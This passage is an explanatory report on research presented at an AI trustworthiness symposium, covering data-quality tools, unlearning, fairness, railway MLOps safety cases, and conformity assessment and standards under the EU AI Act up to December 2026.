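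Their own method keeps track of these comparisons. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, it corrects the model in a single step, with some random noise added during training. They prove that the result is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained model, and report that it stays close to retraining in accuracy and fairness. The proof requires a simple type of training objective, which deep neural networks generally do not have. For a given accuracy, making the model fairer also leaves less room for the noise that unlearning needs.

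Job-matching models can be unfair. In *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023) tested nine ways of matching people to jobs by their skills. All nine tended to suggest occupations with a similar share of women to the person's current one (correlations of 0.57 to 0.72). The researchers had no real hiring data, so they simulated the matches from lists of skills.

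The symposium's other paper on risks was about the theft of models. An owner can recognise a stolen copy by its watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's behaviour such as a prearranged answer to certain unusual inputs. In *Protecting ownership rights of ML models using watermarking*, Kapusta, Mattioli and Addad (2024) consider watermarking in light of adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to mislead a model.

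### Checking the data

Some faults are easier to find before training. ECS and QI² are two tools for finding them by comparing pairs of records. Both are part of a method for developing neural networks that Thomas Waschulzik, now at Siemens Mobility, described in his 1999 doctoral thesis. Similar inputs should usually have similar outputs, so if two images look almost the same but are labeled "1" and "7", somebody should check them.

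ECS sorts the pairs into four sets by whether their inputs are close or far apart and whether their outputs are. A record with many close neighbours with different outputs is a possible outlier. A record with hardly any close neighbours is isolated, which suggests a rare or faulty input.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2023), in *ECS*, tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They flagged an image if more than 180 of its 200 nearest neighbours were close to it but had a different label. With ten digits, random labels would give about 180, so a flagged image's label matches its neighbours' labels less often than chance. The tool flagged 804 images, and the nine shown in the paper all look odd.

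They suggest that removing such images could improve the data. That would make sense for mislabeled images, but an oddly written 7 labeled "7" is a correct example of a difficult case, and developers of a critical system may need more of those.

QI² calculates a number for how irregular the relation between inputs and outputs is. It divides every distance by the average distance of its kind, so that inputs and outputs are comparable, and then takes

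score = average over all pairs of (input distance − output distance)²

For example, three records with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 0, 10 and 20 score 0, because the output grows in proportion to the input. If someone enters the last output as 0 by mistake, the score rises to 1.69. The tool repeats the calculation for larger and larger neighbourhoods around each record and plots the results, so an analyst can select an unusual region of the plot and look at the records plotted there.

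*QI2* (Geerkens, Sieberichs et al., 2023) also used MNIST. A popular method for plotting such data in two dimensions showed the nines as one tidy cluster, but QI² showed that only two of the roughly 6,000 nines had 300 nearest neighbours that were all nines. The paper proposes turning such findings into a requirement that an assessor can check. Someone would have to verify the label of every potential outlier in neighbourhoods of 10 to 50 examples, with the range depending on how critical the system is.

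Both tools depend on a sensible measure of distance. Comparing images pixel by pixel works for small, centred digits, but Sieberichs and colleagues note that it usually works badly. Neither paper tests the tools on railway scenes or shows that correcting the data makes a model safer.

Experts sometimes disagree about the right label. In *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance*, Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023) used an interactive tool to examine how well a model detected bleeding in 490 head scans. The model detected 155 of the 161 cases in which all four sets of expert labels showed a bleed, but only 3 of the 25 in which just one did. The other 22 may include both bleeds that the model missed and mistakes by the expert.

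One way around this problem is to test a learning method on a task with a known answer. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier version of the work they presented at AITA. It compares five algorithms' decision trees with reference trees, which serve as the correct answer. The more often an algorithm's trees are equivalent to the reference trees, the more reason a developer has to trust it on data with no known answer.

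## How does an assessment lead to certification under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must show that certain AI systems meet its requirements before selling them. For most of these systems, the company does the assessment itself and nobody issues a certificate. In March 2023 the Act was still a proposal, so the symposium's papers discuss a draft. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, but its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

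An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses including biometric identification, education, recruitment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is also high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

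A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For high-risk AI, these requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out such assessments. A product that follows a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company may choose another solution, but must show that it is at least as good.

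### The draft and its weak points

Thelisson and Verma (2024), in *Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach*, describe the procedure in the Council's version of November 2022. In most cases the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, carries it out:

1. Check that the company's quality management system, its documented rules for designing, testing and maintaining the product, complies with the Act.
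2. Check that the technical documentation shows the system meeting each requirement.
3. Check that the actual development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, keep it for ten years and put the CE marking on the product.

An importer or distributor takes on the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own name or changes its intended purpose. Among the Annex III uses, the draft Act required a notified body to assess the system only for remote biometric identification, and only if the provider had not followed harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications.

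Providers have the expertise to assess their own systems, but Thelisson and Verma point out that providers also have a conflict of interest and may prefer not to disclose everything. Providers even decide whether their own system is high-risk. Thelisson and Verma wanted the law to clarify who bears the burden of proof, and they complain that the draft gave little guidance on how to assess a system or monitor it in use.

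The adopted text settles only some of this. The three checks in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), Springlex's copy of the annex, are the same as the first three above. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its reasons before selling it, and the authorities should be able to request them. The conflict of interest remains. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows the Commission to require notified bodies for more Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

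Thelisson and Verma expected a new assessment after any major change, such as retraining the model on new data. Under Article 43, however, a change to a system that continues to learn in use does not trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the change at the time of the first assessment.

To fill the gap in guidance, Thelisson and Verma present careAI, three online questionnaire tools from Thelisson's AI Transparency Institute. They cover the trustworthiness of the system, the company's quality management and its wider digital responsibility. Each question has a weight, and a weighted mean produces a score for each dimension and an overall grade, with A the best. Averaging is a bigger problem here than in a general trust score, because a system must meet every legal requirement. Thelisson and Verma say trade secrets prevent them from describing the tools further, so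 outsiders cannot check the weights. Their claim that the tools ensure compliance with the Act is therefore hard to accept, particularly as they made it before the text was final.

### Three systems under the adopted law

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under Annex III because it is used in recruitment. The exemption for minor tasks would not apply, because a ranking influences who gets an interview. The provider must assess the system itself, which the Act calls internal control, and no outsider has to see the evidence before the first sale. The provider might check that its training data represent the likely applicants, that a recruiter can overrule the ranking, and that the documentation gives separate error rates for women and men. It then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

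These duties start on 2 December 2027. A provider that puts the software on the market before then can keep selling it without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Even so, under the July 2026 amendment, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

In the second case, a provider has not applied harmonised standards to a system that identifies people from a distance by their faces. The provider must have a notified body of its choice assess the system. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

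The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, it can access the training and test data and require further tests or run its own. It can ask for access to the model only when other ways of checking are not enough. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for at most four years, and audits the provider periodically. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full can choose internal control instead of assessment by a notified body.

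A railway-signal detector, like the one in the symposium's study of conformal prediction, follows neither route because rail is in Section B of Annex I, through Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system. Products in Section B are governed by their sector's own law, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the manufacturer adds the AI requirements to the product's existing assessment. The Act also amends the rail directive, according to the Act's full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July 2026 amendment changed Annex I only by moving machinery from Section A to Section B, so rail remains in Section B.

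The Act can therefore classify the detector as high-risk without requiring its maker to do an AI Act assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) confirms that no such procedure currently applies to Section B products. The European Union expects the sector laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". It set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for machinery but none for rail. It now lets member states permit real-world tests of such systems under a plan the authorities have agreed.

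Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticise the Act's reliance on older product laws more generally. A product counts as high-risk only if its own law already requires an outside assessment, which they think does not properly account for the risks specific to AI. If that law lets the manufacturer assess the product alone, adding AI would not make the product high-risk by this route, however badly the AI might fail.

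### From risk to verdict

The Act sets out what a provider must show, but an assessor still needs a method. In his invited talk, Maximilian Poretschkin presented Fraunhofer IAIS's assessment catalogue. In the abstract on AAAI's site, he argues that independent assessments can promote trust in AI. The law will require some assessments, while companies may want others to insure a system or build a strong brand.

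Wrobel (2022), in *Assessing AI Trustworthiness*, a talk given three months before the symposium, explains how the catalogue works. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. The assessor first works down from general concerns to specific criteria:

1. For each dimension, judge how much harm a failure could do in this particular use. If the answer is "low", leave the dimension out.
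2. Divide each remaining dimension into risk areas, which are the possible malfunctions, and analyse them.
3. Set a target for each risk area, with criteria that are measurable where possible.

The developer then documents the measures it has taken for the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and its operation. The assessor works back up from these measures, judging whether together they meet each criterion, then whether they control the risks in each risk area and each dimension. Finally, the assessor compares the dimensions, since they can conflict. For example, keeping detailed records of users' requests may make a system more transparent but less private.

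Fraunhofer tried the catalogue on a media company's prototype that wrote football reports from live match data. The assessment focused on reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control. The assessors identified risks and weaknesses and drew up requirements and recommendations for using such texts. To give an invented example, one reliability risk would be a report that names the wrong scorer. The target might be at most one such error in 1,000 reports, and the evidence might include a program that compares every name with the match data and a test on past matches.

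The result is an argument rather than a score, so a reader who disagrees can find the step they dispute. But the first step, in which the assessor chooses the dimensions, is important because nobody will collect evidence on a dimension that is left out.

Stefan Wrobel, the institute's director, argued in his AITA keynote that technical results about algorithms and models are necessary but not sufficient. According to his abstract, an assessment must also consider regulation and the whole system in its social and economic setting. His earlier talk included the example of a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. When 11 clinics in Thailand used it for eight months, they had problems that testing the model alone on good images would not have revealed. The system rejected over 20 per cent of the scans because of poor image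 quality, so staff had to retake images or look after the patients in other ways. Processing the images over the internet also caused long delays.

AITA's paper on ethical risk assessment presents a tool for the early part of an assessment. It provides a structured process for identifying, analysing and evaluating the risks of a particular application in its setting. The tool quantifies several dimensions of risk and displays the results visually so that an organisation can decide where to act. The paper is conceptual and includes no new data, so it is unclear whether two assessors using the tool would reach similar results.

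The US standards institute NIST offers a voluntary alternative, the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023, two months before the symposium. Elham Tabassi of NIST was one of the keynote speakers. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and its risks), measure, and manage. Each organisation decides how much of it to adopt. NIST does not certify the result, so when a supplier says it uses the framework, customers learn little about how well it does so.

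### Updating a model without losing the safety case

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) covers a driverless regional train that detects obstacles on the track, a system that the Act leaves to railway law. MLOps combines the development and operation of machine-learning software, so that experience in service leads to frequent new releases. The paper's process adds a safety assessment before each release.

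Makers of railway software normally update it only every few months or years, because each new assessment takes so long. A machine-learning model needs more frequent updates, since its training data cannot cover every situation, its surroundings change and new laws may demand new tests. Zeller and colleagues also note that no safety standard yet describes how to develop or approve safety-critical systems based on machine learning. Their process has three strands, which run partly in parallel:

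| Strand | Stages |
|---|---|
| System engineering | Domain analysis; system specification; detailed architecture; conventional software; combining the model with that software; tests in simulation; tests on the real hardware; field tests; operation |
| Data and model | Data preparation; model design; training; verification |
| Safety | Hazard and risk analysis; failure and deficiency analysis; safety concept; safety case; independent assessment; monitoring in service |

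The domain analysis defines the operational design domain, which the safety engineers use to identify hazards and set safety goals. They then look for possible causes of the hazards, including cases where nothing breaks but the detector isn't good enough. As they refine the architecture, they repeat this analysis and work out a safety concept, the argument for why the train will be safe enough.

Meanwhile, the data team collects rare cases, checks the labels and applies quality indicators. These indicators come from the same thesis as the symposium's two data-quality tools. After training, the team measures KPIs such as uncertainty and robustness. If the model falls short, the team can return to any earlier stage of its strand.

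The engineers combine the model with the conventional software and test the result in simulation, then on the real hardware. Field tests start in "shadow mode", in which the new software runs without controlling the train. It takes control on test tracks only after that. Independent assessors review the evidence before the train enters service. In operation, monitoring software checks for situations that the developers did not foresee. When it detects one, the train should respond safely, for instance by switching to a safe state, and the data go into the next version.

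The safety case is the hardest part to keep up to date. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Zeller and colleagues arrange it as a tree, with the overall claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence such as test results at the bottom.

Retraining can change a neural network's behaviour on any image, including images it used to handle correctly. If the team adds pictures of snow and retrains the detector, much of the hazard analysis still holds, but the test results in the tree come from a model the train no longer uses. Repeating every test takes time, and reusing an old result is safe only if someone can show that the update did not affect it.

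The paper lists as open challenges how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the operational design domain changes, how assessors can reuse earlier results for a changed system, and which measurements should count as evidence. It is an outline, and the full process had yet to be built and tried on an industrial case.

### The position in December 2026

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements:

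| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union cited delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities as its reasons. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. Thelisson and Verma had reported a deadline of 31 January 2025 for them. In November 2025 the Commission was still pressing the committee for "long-overdue" work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

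By then, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to save time by skipping the formal vote on some drafts. National members and other interested parties comment on a draft in an enquiry, and a vote normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the vote is now unnecessary if the enquiry is positive. The committee will deal with any comments in the next version, so the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

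According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the law and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. At least one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

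EVS, Estonia's standards body, describes EN 18286 as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 helps providers meet Article 17, on quality management. But it will not be enough for a biometric provider to avoid a notified body, because the provider also needs standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as data and accuracy. The same is true of manufacturers whose product law lets them skip an outside assessment if they follow standards.

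Notified bodies do not seem to be ready either, judging by the transitional rules. A body that already assesses products under a Section A law may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked its independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, only about six months before the requirements start to apply to products. Biometric systems, however, need a body designated under the AI Act itself. The amendment also introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess, from expert systems to AI agents.

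Poretschkin, one of the symposium's organisers, led the group on assessment and certification for Germany's standardisation roadmap on AI. The sponsor Zertifizierte KI involved the German standards institute DIN, and Zeller and colleagues planned to discuss their railway process with JTC 21. These links do not establish that any method from AITA was included in EN 18286 or another European standard.
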